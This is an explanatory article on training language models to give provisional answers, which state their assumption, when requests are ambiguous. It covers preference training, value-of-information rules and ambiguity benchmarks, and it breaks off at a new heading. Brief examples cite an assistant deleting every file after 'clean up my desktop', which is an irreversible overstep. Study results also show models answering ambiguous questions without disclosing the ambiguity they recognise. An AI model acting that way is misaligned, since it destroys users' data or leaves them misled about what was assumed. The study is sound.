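# Training Language Models to Give Provisional Answers When a Request Is Underspecified

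## Provisional answers, commitments and preference training

A request is underspecified when the best response depends on which interpretation the user intended or on information the user left out. Such requests are common because speakers omit what they expect a listener to infer from the situation. This works well between people who share a situation, but an AI assistant serves strangers and usually sees only the text they type, so it often has to respond without the missing information. It can answer under one interpretation, cover several, ask the user, or decline.

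Preference training strongly influences which of these a model tends to do. In this stage, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. If the people or programs making those judgements favour answers that look finished, the model will learn to produce them, even when half the users meant something else.

### One question, six responses

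Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give the example "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" It comes from AmbigQA, a collection of real search-engine questions for which annotators wrote out the possible interpretations. The question could refer to the University of Louisville's men's team or its women's team. As of 2025, the men's team officially had two championships, from 1980 and 1986, and the women's team had none. An assistant could respond in at least six ways.

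| Response | Possible wording | What reaches a user who meant the women's team |
|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | "Louisville has two national championships, from 1980 and 1986." | A wrong number and no sign that anything is off |
| Provisional answer | "Taking this as the men's team: two, from 1980 and 1986. If you meant the women's team, just say so." | The other team's number, plainly labelled, and a one-line way to fix it |
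| Multi-answer | "The men's team has two, from 1980 and 1986. The women's team has none." | The right number, plus one to skip |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the men's team or the women's team?" | No number until the user replies |
| Vague hedge | "I'm not completely sure, but I think it might be two." | A wrong number and a doubt that points nowhere |
| Abstention | "I can't give a number, because the question doesn't say which team." | No number, though the user learns what to add |

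A provisional answer is a usable answer that shows the assumption it rests on, such as "Taking this as the men's team", and lets the user change it easily. A commitment adopts one interpretation and hides the alternatives or makes them hard to return to. Which of the six responses is best depends on how likely each interpretation is, how serious a mistake would be, and how much a question would inconvenience the user.

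"Provisional answer" is a working term, not an established technical one. The closest label in recent research comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studied deep research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and then write a long report with citations. The paper sorts the agents' replies by whether the agent asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing that the request was underspecified. "Stated an assumption and proceeded" describes the part of a provisional answer that the user sees, but not whether the user can easily change course. Berant and colleagues give their assistant three actions (answer, answer several interpretations, ask), so a provisional answer has no category of its own and would count as plain answering. They also use "hedging" for what the table lists as a multi-answer,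 while linguists mostly keep the word for phrasing that lowers expressed confidence, so this difference alone means that comparisons across papers need some care.

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) distinguishes requests that lack an expected component, requests with an ambiguous word or name, and requests whose wording is clear enough but whose interpretation shifts with the perspective or level of detail. The Louisville question lacks a component because it doesn't say whose championships it means. Its answer also depends somewhat on perspective, because the men's team won a third title in 2013 that the NCAA, the governing body of American college sport, later struck from the record. Somebody who watched that final may well want the answer "three". No response can state every assumption it makes, so the ones worth stating are those that a fair number of users would reject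 and that would change the answer.

### Telling a provisional answer from a commitment

Three tests separate the two. Is the assumption visible? Can the user redirect it cheaply? Has anything happened that nobody can undo?

An assistant can make its interpretation visible by adding a word or so. If it answers "The men's team has two", a user who meant the women's team will notice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a fuller example. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite a correction in case the user "meant a different Rochester". Simply asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation. But when a user asks "Who's on the roster of the giants?", the assistant should ask which of three teams the user means. Giving the San Francisco baseball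 roster is a violation unless the assistant already has reason to think the user follows that team.

The faulty roster names the San Francisco Giants in its opening words, so a football fan would see the mistake at once and could correct it in one line. The reply's form is therefore close to that of a provisional answer. OpenAI objects to "guessing without any context", presumably because none of the three teams is the obvious choice, whereas most people who write "Rochester" probably do mean the one in New York. The three tests classify the form of a response and don't assess whether guessing was wise.

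(Both examples belong to the version of October 2025. OpenAI issued a new one on October 29, 2026, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as organised around five underlying values.)

How easily a user can redirect an assistant depends more on the task than on how the answer is worded. In the simulations of *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays a user with a fixed meaning in mind. If the assistant's answer doesn't fit that meaning, the simulated user replies with one clarifying sentence that steers the assistant without giving the answer away. For a factual question, that sentence is nearly all the extra work a wrong guess causes. Wen and colleagues describe the other extreme, a layperson who discovers only after reading a lengthy report that it addressed the wrong question.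 That person has to work out what went wrong, rephrase the request and have the search run again. Stating an assumption in the first line of the report would spare them the reading, but the agent would already have done the search. A long report can therefore remain close to a commitment even if it opens with a sentence that would make a two-line reply provisional.

Irreversible steps override the other two tests. OpenAI's examples include an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and a text meant for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. Saying "I took this to mean every file" after the deletion doesn't help the user. An assistant that moved the files into a dated folder and said so would have acted provisionally. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists minimising irreversible actions and favouring reversible approaches among the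 things a model should weigh against finishing quickly.

An answer's tone is a poor guide to whether it is provisional or a commitment. "Two, no question, for the men's team; say the word if you want the women's" is provisional, though it sounds certain. The more modest "I think it might be two" is a commitment, because it adopts the men's team without hinting that there was a choice. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people use such language, much of which has little to do with likelihood. Speakers hedge to be polite, hedge more towards a boss or a teacher, and strengthen claims to persuade. They also use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. A model that learns from human text picks up these habits. Even the phrase OpenAI suggests for doubts about intent, "If I understand what you mean", gives the source of the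 doubt but not the interpretation the assistant chose.

### Not knowing what the user means, and not knowing the answer

A vague hedge also fails to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that need different remedies. A model may have both Louisville counts right but be unable to tell which team the user meant. A search of basketball records won't resolve this uncertainty about meaning, but the user can in one word. "What's the population of Paraguay?" has one sensible meaning, but its answer goes out of date. The uncertainty there is only about the facts, and a web search resolves it.

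A question can be ambiguous and also expose a gap in a model's knowledge. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film, so a model that can recall only the 2016 cast faces both problems. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question admits, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. Here world ambiguity is two, and model ambiguity may be two, one or zero. On AmbigQA, larger models could give more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving all of them.

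Tang and colleagues conclude that a model with only one of the answers has no alternative interpretation it can usefully act on, and that a model with several should recognise that any single answer implicitly commits to one interpretation. The first conclusion seems too quick for provisional answers, because a model with one answer may still have the information that two films exist. "In the 2016 film it was Scarlett Johansson; I don't know about the 1967 one" is a good provisional answer, and it requires information that the 1967 film exists but not the answer for that film.

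Ulmer and colleagues summarise a related distinction from statistics between data uncertainty (ambiguity, randomness or noise in the input) and model uncertainty (a lack of knowledge that more training data can usually correct). Ambiguity about the user's meaning is a form of data uncertainty. In a conversation, the model can resolve it by asking the user, although the standard account treats data uncertainty as unresolvable.

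Combining uncertainty about what the user meant and uncertainty about the facts into one confidence level misleads the user even when the level is accurate. Suppose a model is certain of both Louisville counts and 70% confident that the user means the men's team. Its chance of satisfying the user with "two" is 70%, and "I'm fairly confident it's two" reports that chance accurately. But the user will think the model is unsure about basketball history and may check a number the model was certain of.

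Abstention can look like a safety refusal. A model abstains when the information it needs is missing or unknown, whereas it refuses for safety when it could answer but doing so might cause harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the pill's name. Guessing ibuprofen is a violation, and so is replying only "I can't answer that", which leaves the user unsure whether a sharper photograph would help or the subject is off limits.

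Wording does not reliably separate refusals from abstentions. OpenAI accepts "I'm not aware of any such applications" as a reply to someone probing for a way to make a chemical weapon, but anyone sorting training data by phrasing would label that reply an abstention. If the two categories are mixed, a reward that discourages needless refusals will also discourage a model from admitting that it lacks information.

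### How preference training works, and where a bias could enter

Preference training changes the probability that a language model, called the policy, assigns to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. The label may come from a human rater or another model.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point to a weakness in how developers collect preference labels. Raters usually rank candidates for the assistant's next turn from the conversation so far, without seeing what each would lead to. The researchers suspect that raters therefore favour complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions, which look incomplete. This is speculation, and it compares clarifying questions only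 with direct answers. A provisional answer is somewhere between the two. It contains an answer, but a rater who already took the question to be about the men's team would see the stated assumption as clutter.

Developers then commonly fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the pairs to give any response a numerical score *r*. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

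$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the silent commitment scores 1.2 and the provisional answer 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the commitment is about 62%. Equal scores would give 50%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so if raters chose the commitment in 80% of such comparisons, the difference would end up near 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20.

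A minority interpretation can disappear at this point. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of raters take the Louisville question to be about the men's team and 80% of those prefer the silent commitment because it is shorter, while only 5% of the other raters, who think of the women's team, prefer it. Overall, the commitment wins 57.5% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05), and the reward model scores it about 0.3 higher. That score does not show that the commitment gave 30% of raters a wrong number. Majority voting makes this worse. With enough raters per pair, the commitment wins every vote, so the labels look unanimous and the fitted difference keeps growing for as long as training runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems can come to cater to the one response that the majority accepts, so they keep each annotator's judgement separate.

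Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *y_w* is the preferred response and *y_l* the other one, π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each logarithm measures how much likelier training has made a response, and β, often around 0.1, sets how much a given change counts. If training has raised the log-probability of the commitment by 2 and lowered that of the provisional answer by 3, the bracket comes to 5, and 0.1 × 5 gives the difference of 0.5 from the earlier example, with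 the same 62%. In effect, the policy's own drift away from its starting point serves as the reward.

DPO trains the model on whatever bias the labels contain, and with provisional answers that bias can act quite precisely on the stated assumption. Suppose two responses both begin "Two, from 1980 and 1986." One stops there, and the other adds, "That's the men's team; tell me if you meant the women's." The shared opening contributes equally to both responses' log-ratios and cancels out. If the rater preferred the shorter response, the training signal comes entirely from the choice between stopping and stating the assumption, and it favors stopping.

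Reinforcement learning works differently, in that the policy writes fresh responses during training and a score for each one determines what it should do more of. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a widely used variant in 2024, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces a group of responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and each response receives an advantage:

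$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose a group contains a silent commitment that scores 1.2, a provisional answer at 0.7, a clarifying question at 0.3 and an abstention at −0.2. The mean is 0.5, and the advantages are roughly +1.36, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.36, so the provisional answer becomes slightly more likely in this round. But as the silent commitment becomes more common, the group mean rises towards 1.2, and once it passes 0.7 the provisional answer's advantage turns negative.

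Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small penalty for stating an assumption. If eight responses all give the answer "two", and the four that state an assumption score 0.49 while the others score 0.51, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. The group comparison covers only responses the policy already produces, so when all eight samples commit to one interpretation without saying so, there is no provisional answer to reinforce.

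The scoring rule itself can also discourage a model from stating its assumptions. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. But if a developer turned the ranking into scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a model would score higher on average by dropping the hedge whenever its guess was more likely to be right than wrong. If the grader mistook stated assumptions for hedges, training would discourage those too. The ranking also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, but "two" is right for one person who asks about Louisville and wrong for another.

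Finally, the simulated user may have no chance to correct the assistant's assumption. Berant and colleagues end the training conversation as soon as the assistant gives an answer, and they penalize every word of that answer. Zhang and colleagues likewise let the simulated user reply to a clarifying question but not to an answer. Under such rules, inviting a correction lengthens the answer but can never increase the reward, because the user does not get another turn.

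## Working out the best response to an underspecified request

Developers have to work out which response to an underspecified request is best before they can reward it. Decision theory has had a rule for this since the 1960s: gather information when the expected improvement to the decision is large enough to justify gathering it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models that must choose between asking the user a question and acting on the information they already have.

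### When a question is worth asking

The calculation starts from a belief *b*, which gives each interpretation θ a probability. Each available action *a* has a utility *U*(θ, *a*), meaning how well it serves a user who meant θ. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

In the Louisville question, the assistant might be 70% confident that the user means the men's team. If an answer is worth 1 when it fits the user's meaning and 0 when it doesn't, answering for the men's team has an expected value of 0.7 and answering for the women's team has an expected value of 0.3, so *V*(*b*) is 0.7.

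A question *q* can bring several replies *y*, and each would change the belief to some new *b_y*. The value of the question is the average value of acting after the reply, minus the value of acting now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

If the assistant asks "The men's team or the women's?", either reply lets it give the right number, which is worth 1. Answering without asking is worth 0.7, so the question adds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If we subtract 0.1 for the user's effort in reading and answering it, the net value is 0.2, and the assistant should ask. When there are several possible questions, the assistant picks the one with the highest net value, and it stops asking when no question has a positive net value.

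This differs from asking whenever confidence is low, because the value of a question also depends on the stakes. If a correct answer were worth 10, the same question would be worth 3. A question is worth nothing if the best answer is the same whatever the user replies, even if the reply, as with "Is this for a quiz?", might reveal a good deal about the user.

A language model doesn't come with explicit probabilities for each interpretation, so Dong and colleagues prompt it to estimate them, predict what a user with each interpretation would reply, and re-estimate the probabilities after each predicted reply. The questions have to be yes-or-no or multiple-choice, which limits the number of possible replies. The method is applied when the model is in use and involves no training, but the same calculation can supply labels or rewards for training.

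### How well the rule works

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks. The first was a game of Twenty Questions with unequal stakes, in which the model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or one of 15 diseases for 10. In the second, the model saw five of a traveller's past choices and predicted which of three new flights the traveller would prefer. The third was set in an online shop, where the researchers removed details from the request, so that a request for a medium red Adidas t-shirt might become "buy a t-shirt". They compared the rule with policies under which the model never asked questions, asked a fixed number, asked when it judged a question necessary, or asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

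In the guessing game, with a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the rule and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. The totals work out to ten animal games plus one diagnosis, so a perfect score would be 20. A policy that always asked 20 questions about the animal and ten about the disease scored slightly higher than the rule, at 14.40, because another question is nearly always worth asking when the penalty is that small. At a penalty of 0.05, that policy dropped to 6.00 and the rule led with about 9.1. In the flight task, the rule earned as much reward with an average of 1.5 questions as a fixed policy did with four.

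Two games show why the stakes matter. In the diagnosis game, the threshold policy would have stopped at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome, at 90% confidence. The rule still calculated the value of another question as 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking, so it continued to the thirteenth and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, the rule stopped after eight questions with the right animal at only 55% confidence, while the threshold policy would have continued to the seventeenth.

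The results are weaker when the penalty for asking a question is high. With Gemini and a penalty of 0.05, the paper's headline figure has the rule beating the best tuned rival by 1.36 points, but its fuller results for the same model and penalty imply a margin of about 0.26. The rule lost by 0.90 at a penalty of 0.10, and at 0.20 it lost by 0.96 to a policy of never asking. GPT-4.1 also did slightly better in the shop by never asking (0.54) than by following the rule (0.52) when the penalty was 0.05. A policy that asks only when the benefit of a question outweighs the penalty should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks, so the losses suggest that the models overvalued their questions.

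The model's estimates of a question's value may have had to be too high, because the method looks only one question ahead. With 100 equally likely animals, a yes-or-no question that halves the field raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so its exact value under this method is 0.01. If each question carried a penalty of 0.05, a model using exact values would guess at once, even though seven such questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. Early in the published animal game, the model estimated a question's value at 0.26. Such a high estimate made up for looking only one question ahead in a long game, but it probably also led to too many questions when the penalty for each was higher.

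Dong and colleagues describe their method as free of tuning. That is true of the threshold, but somebody still has to decide what a question costs and what a right answer is worth, and the paper sets both by assumption. (Berant and colleagues instead train a model to take two such costs as inputs.)

In all these experiments, acting ended the conversation, so asking was compared only with answers that nobody could correct, which favours asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* covers answers that can be corrected. Its method, REVOIR, values an answer at its immediate reward plus whatever the assistant could gain by trying again after a correction, minus a penalty for that correction. The assistant asks a question only if asking and then making the same kind of attempt scores higher.

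The main test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions paired with the conditions that would settle their meaning. When an answer ended the conversation, a small Llama model using REVOIR asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions on average, depending on how many words the user was prepared to read and write. When the simulated user could object to an answer, the model asked only 1.0 to 2.7 questions and received about 1.3 corrections. Its answers also improved slightly, from about 0.54 to about 0.57 on a scale where the same model scored 0.49 by answering directly and 0.62 when shown the correct answer. A policy that asked questions until it was certain enough went from about four questions to ten when the user could object, because it doesn't account for the possibility that a correction might take less effort than a question.

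The researchers also tried REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks for somebody with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Corrections were not possible in this setting. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model.

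Neither test included provisional answers as a separate option. In the test with corrections, stating an assumption would help little, because the simulated user has access to the intended meaning and checks every answer against it. REVOIR sets the probability of a correction equal to the probability that its leading interpretation is wrong. Both therefore assume that users always notice when they have been misunderstood.

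### Adding the provisional answer

Real users sometimes don't notice, and helping them to do so is the point of a stated assumption. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant chose the right interpretation, *d* the chance that a user notices and corrects a wrong one, *r* the cost of making that correction, and *e* the cost of stating the assumption. Then an answer is worth

$$\text{value} = p + (1-p)\,d\,(1-r) - e$$

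A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess that the user corrects scores 1 − *r*, and a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice scores 0.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let *r* be 0.2. If the assistant commits to an interpretation without saying so, 30% of misunderstood users notice. If it states its assumption, 90% notice, but the extra words reduce the value of the response by 0.01 for every user. A clarifying question reduces the value by 0.1, and a multi-answer reduces it by 0.15 because every user has to read past something they didn't want. With either of these two, all users end up with the right answer.

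| Response | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.7, irreversible error costing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | 0.924 | 0.772 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Provisional answer | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Clarifying question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Multi-answer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | not available |

At *p* = 0.7, the provisional answer is much better than the silent commitment and about as good as asking. Asking is better than the provisional answer when *p* is below about 0.68, and better than the silent commitment when *p* is below about 0.87. So a developer who compared only silent commitments with asking would train the model to ask when *p* is between 0.68 and 0.87, where on these numbers a provisional answer serves users better.

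The same reversal happens with the value-of-information rule, which considers only the actions on its list. At *p* = 0.7, if silent commitment is the best action on the list, *V*(*b*) is 0.772 and the question is worth 0.228. That exceeds the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should ask. Adding the provisional answer to the list raises *V*(*b*) to 0.906, and the question is then worth only 0.094, which is less than the penalty.

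The last column covers irreversible actions, where a mistake scores −2 instead of 0. Acting is then worth about 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1, with or without a stated assumption. Stating the assumption makes the result very slightly worse, because it adds words without preventing any harm. Acting would beat asking only if *p* exceeded about 0.97. A multi-answer isn't possible here, since an assistant can't both delete the files and keep them.

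Many errors do more harm than a wasted reply but less than a deleted folder. For example, a user who repeats a wrong basketball statistic in a talk is worse off than one who never got an answer. If each unnoticed error carries a penalty of 1, the provisional answer's score at *p* = 0.7 falls from 0.906 to 0.876, which is below the question's score, and the silent commitment's score falls to 0.562.

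This comparison leaves out two responses from the Louisville table. A vague hedge takes about as many words as a stated assumption but doesn't show the user which interpretation the model chose, so *d* probably stays close to 0.3. Abstaining and naming the missing information works like a clumsy question, since the user has to turn it into a new request.

The size of a gap matters when these values become training labels. At *p* = 0.7, the provisional answer and the silent commitment differ by 0.134, so that preference pair has a clear winner. The provisional answer and the question differ by only 0.006, far less than any plausible error in the inputs. It is better to mark that pair as a tie or leave it out than to make raters choose.

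The penalty for a multi-answer also deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. In the CondAmbigQA experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The scoring rubric did not deduct points for length or for covering meanings the user hadn't intended, so the penalty for a multi-answer was effectively zero. With no penalty, listing every answer would be the best response in the invented example at any *p*.

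### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 gives similar guidance without the numbers. It favours attempting the task and stating assumptions unless an error would have serious consequences, as in the Rochester example. It also tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, to ask questions "as appropriate", and to take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse. In the terms used above, *r* is low in most conversation, so the assistant should answer unless *r* is high or the damage would be permanent, in which case it should ask.

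The October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec puts more emphasis on working out what people mean. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to understand someone's intentions. An assistant that remembers a user's interest in women's basketball can raise *p* without asking a question. The update also removes much of the detailed style guidance.

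Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar, so the preference for trying first has probably survived. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. This is a real weakness for underspecified requests. Readers don't need an example to see that an assistant should confirm before wiping a disk. They need guidance most when asking and answering are almost equally good, because a small change in the situation should then change the response.

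Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the model should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for help with the typos in a letter probably wants a misused word fixed even if a spellchecker would pass it, and probably doesn't want the second paragraph rewritten. This advice is meant to help the model find the most likely interpretation, and so raise *p*, but it doesn't settle what to do when two interpretations are still plausible after a careful reading. It also warns against overly liberal edits, which users may find hard to catch because they can change a letter's meaning in places its author won't reread.

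### Asking first or answering first

One reason for assistants to ask first is that they guess badly. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, gave 14 models deliberately vague requests in shopping, professional work and computing. For example, "I need something to keep him busy" was a request for a particular toy excavator. Each model could talk to a simulated user without limit before starting work. When the conversation ended, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the user's real task first among 15 candidates. On average, the models did so 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computing, while people who took the assistant's role reached 48%.

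If *p* is really about 0.3, the formula gives 0.47 for a silent commitment and 0.79 for a provisional answer, well short of the 0.90 for a question that settles the matter. Dong and colleagues add that making the model more capable can't close this gap, because "book a flight to London" doesn't include the traveller's budget.

Another concern is that someone given a finished itinerary may accept it without working out what they would have preferred. If so, a complete and polished answer has a lower *d* than a rough one, and stating the assumption may only partly make up for that.

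One argument for answering first is that every user has to answer a question, but only misunderstood users have to make a correction. At *p* = 0.7, seven users in ten answer a question that makes no difference to what they get. A correction also provides much the same information as a reply to a question would, which is why REVOIR asked less when corrections were possible. Asking also depends on the user replying. In the invented example, if one user in ten gives up instead, the value of asking falls from 0.90 to 0.80, below that of the provisional answer even at *p* = 0.5. Questions can also require people to reveal things they would rather keep private, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

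Dai and colleagues' own results complicate the case for asking clarifying questions. A small Qwen model held conversations of six to eight turns on average and still identified the right task only 16% to 25% of the time. Asking more questions doesn't help much if the questions are poor. The paper also describes users whose goals are exploratory or even inconsistent. These users may not be able to answer "What kind of toy?" but could easily look at a toy drum and say no, so a provisional answer may be a better way to find out what they want than a question.

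Both camps could accept the formula and still disagree, because they are often describing different tasks and so put different numbers into it. The result depends heavily on *d*, the share of misunderstood users who notice the stated assumption and act on it. At *p* = 0.7, with the other numbers unchanged, a provisional answer beats a question only if *d* is at least 0.875. Anyone who thinks people skim will find that hard to believe. The effort of correction, *r*, matters almost as much. With *d* at 0.9, asking is better once *r* exceeds about 0.22. A one-line reply about basketball can probably stay under that, but a long research report that has to be run again cannot. With *r* at 0.8, the provisional answer is worth 0.74, and asking is better unless *p* is above roughly 0.89.

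### Estimating the quantities, and getting them wrong

An assistant can estimate *p* by listing interpretations of the request and scoring them. REVOIR has a model propose five, rate from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and rescale the ratings so that they add up to one. If the user meant something that isn't among the five, the rescaled ratings leave no probability for it, so *p* comes out too high.

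The probabilities can also be unreliable. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher. Dai and colleagues found that larger models in a family ranked the true task higher but were not consistently better calibrated. The largest Qwen model was confidently right more often than the smallest, but also confidently wrong more often.

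Records of real conversations can't separate *p* from *d* on their own, because users who got the right answer look the same in the log as users who got a wrong one and didn't object. The log shows only how often users correct the assistant, which is (1 − *p*) × *d*. Suppose users correct 9% of answers. The assistant might be guessing right 70% of the time, with 30% of misunderstood users objecting, or it might be guessing right 90% of the time, with 90% of misunderstood users objecting. With *r* at 0.2, answers are worth 0.77 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

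Measuring *d* takes an experiment. Researchers could give participants a goal, have the assistant answer under a different interpretation, and count how many participants object when the answer states its assumption and when it doesn't. The goal should arise from a task the participants are doing. If the experimenters announce the goal and ask whether the answer fits, they prompt people to check, and the estimate of *d* will be too high. The same sessions could measure *r* by timing how long people take to get from a wrong answer to the right one and counting how many give up.

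Simulated users are a doubtful substitute. In a small check of the simulator used with REVOIR, nine annotators read the user's intended meaning and judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 conversations. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulator rejected, and the simulator had accepted 7 of the 15 answers they rejected. Reading the intended meaning beforehand is also the kind of prompting that inflates *d*. The researchers separately tested users who brushed off a fifth of the assistant's requests with replies like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still performed well. That test covers unhelpful replies more than users who never notice a mistake.

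Some errors in these estimates do more harm than others. Suppose the assistant thinks *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, and so answers when it should have asked. Answering with a stated assumption is then worth 0.878, slightly less than the 0.90 from asking, while a silent commitment is worth only 0.696. Stating the assumption therefore also protects against overconfidence, as long as users read it. If they often don't, and *d* is 0.5 rather than 0.9, a provisional answer at *p* = 0.7 is worth 0.81, and the assistant should have asked.

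An error in the training setup affects every example in the same direction. A simulated user who catches every mistake sets *d* at 1 whether or not the assistant states its assumption. At *p* = 0.7, the silent commitment is then worth 0.94, the provisional answer 0.93 and the question 0.90, so training would favour the response that serves inattentive people worst. The simulations of Zhang and colleagues and of Berant and colleagues give the user no turn after an answer, which in effect sets *d* at 0. The question is then worth 0.90, the silent commitment 0.70 and the provisional answer 0.69. The two setups differ on whether asking is best, but in both, stating the assumption lowers the answer's value by 0.01 and has no benefit. A simulator can reward stating the assumption only if its users are more likely to catch a mistake when they have been told what the assistant assumed.

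## Measuring how models respond to underspecified requests

Before changing a model's rewards, a developer needs to measure how often the model already gives each of the six responses. Repeating the measurement after training shows what the training changed. Existing studies supply most of the parts for such a test, but their labels usually don't include provisional answers, so they mainly compare answering with asking or waiting.

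### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

A model that answers an ambiguous question without comment may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. To find out which, *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. The models answered the questions in one run and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another. GPT-5-nano then marked whether each response from the first run contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

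Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 85.7%. No model asked a clarifying question about more than 4.9% of them or refused more than 1.7%. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether these questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models said that more than half were.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
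|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it. False alarms, where a model calls a clear question ambiguous, weaken that conclusion. Qwen2.5-14B called nearly 70% of questions ambiguous whether or not they were, so it barely told the two kinds apart. The gap between the first two columns measures recognition better than the first column alone, and it is only about 24 points for the best models. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

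GPT-4o's results support their claim better. When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, it classified 62.4% of the ambiguous questions and 35.8% of the clear ones as ambiguous, so it distinguished them better than before. It also stopped asking for clarification on ambiguous questions.

The study probably makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, for two reasons. The prompt asked for a direct answer, which may have discouraged questions. AmbigQA's annotators also searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, so they marked as ambiguous some questions that most people would read in only one way. The paper *Who is the richest club in the championship?* mostly avoids AmbigQA's labels for this reason. All ten models are old by late 2026, so the percentages are more useful as a template than as a description of current assistants.

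### What "direct answer" leaves out

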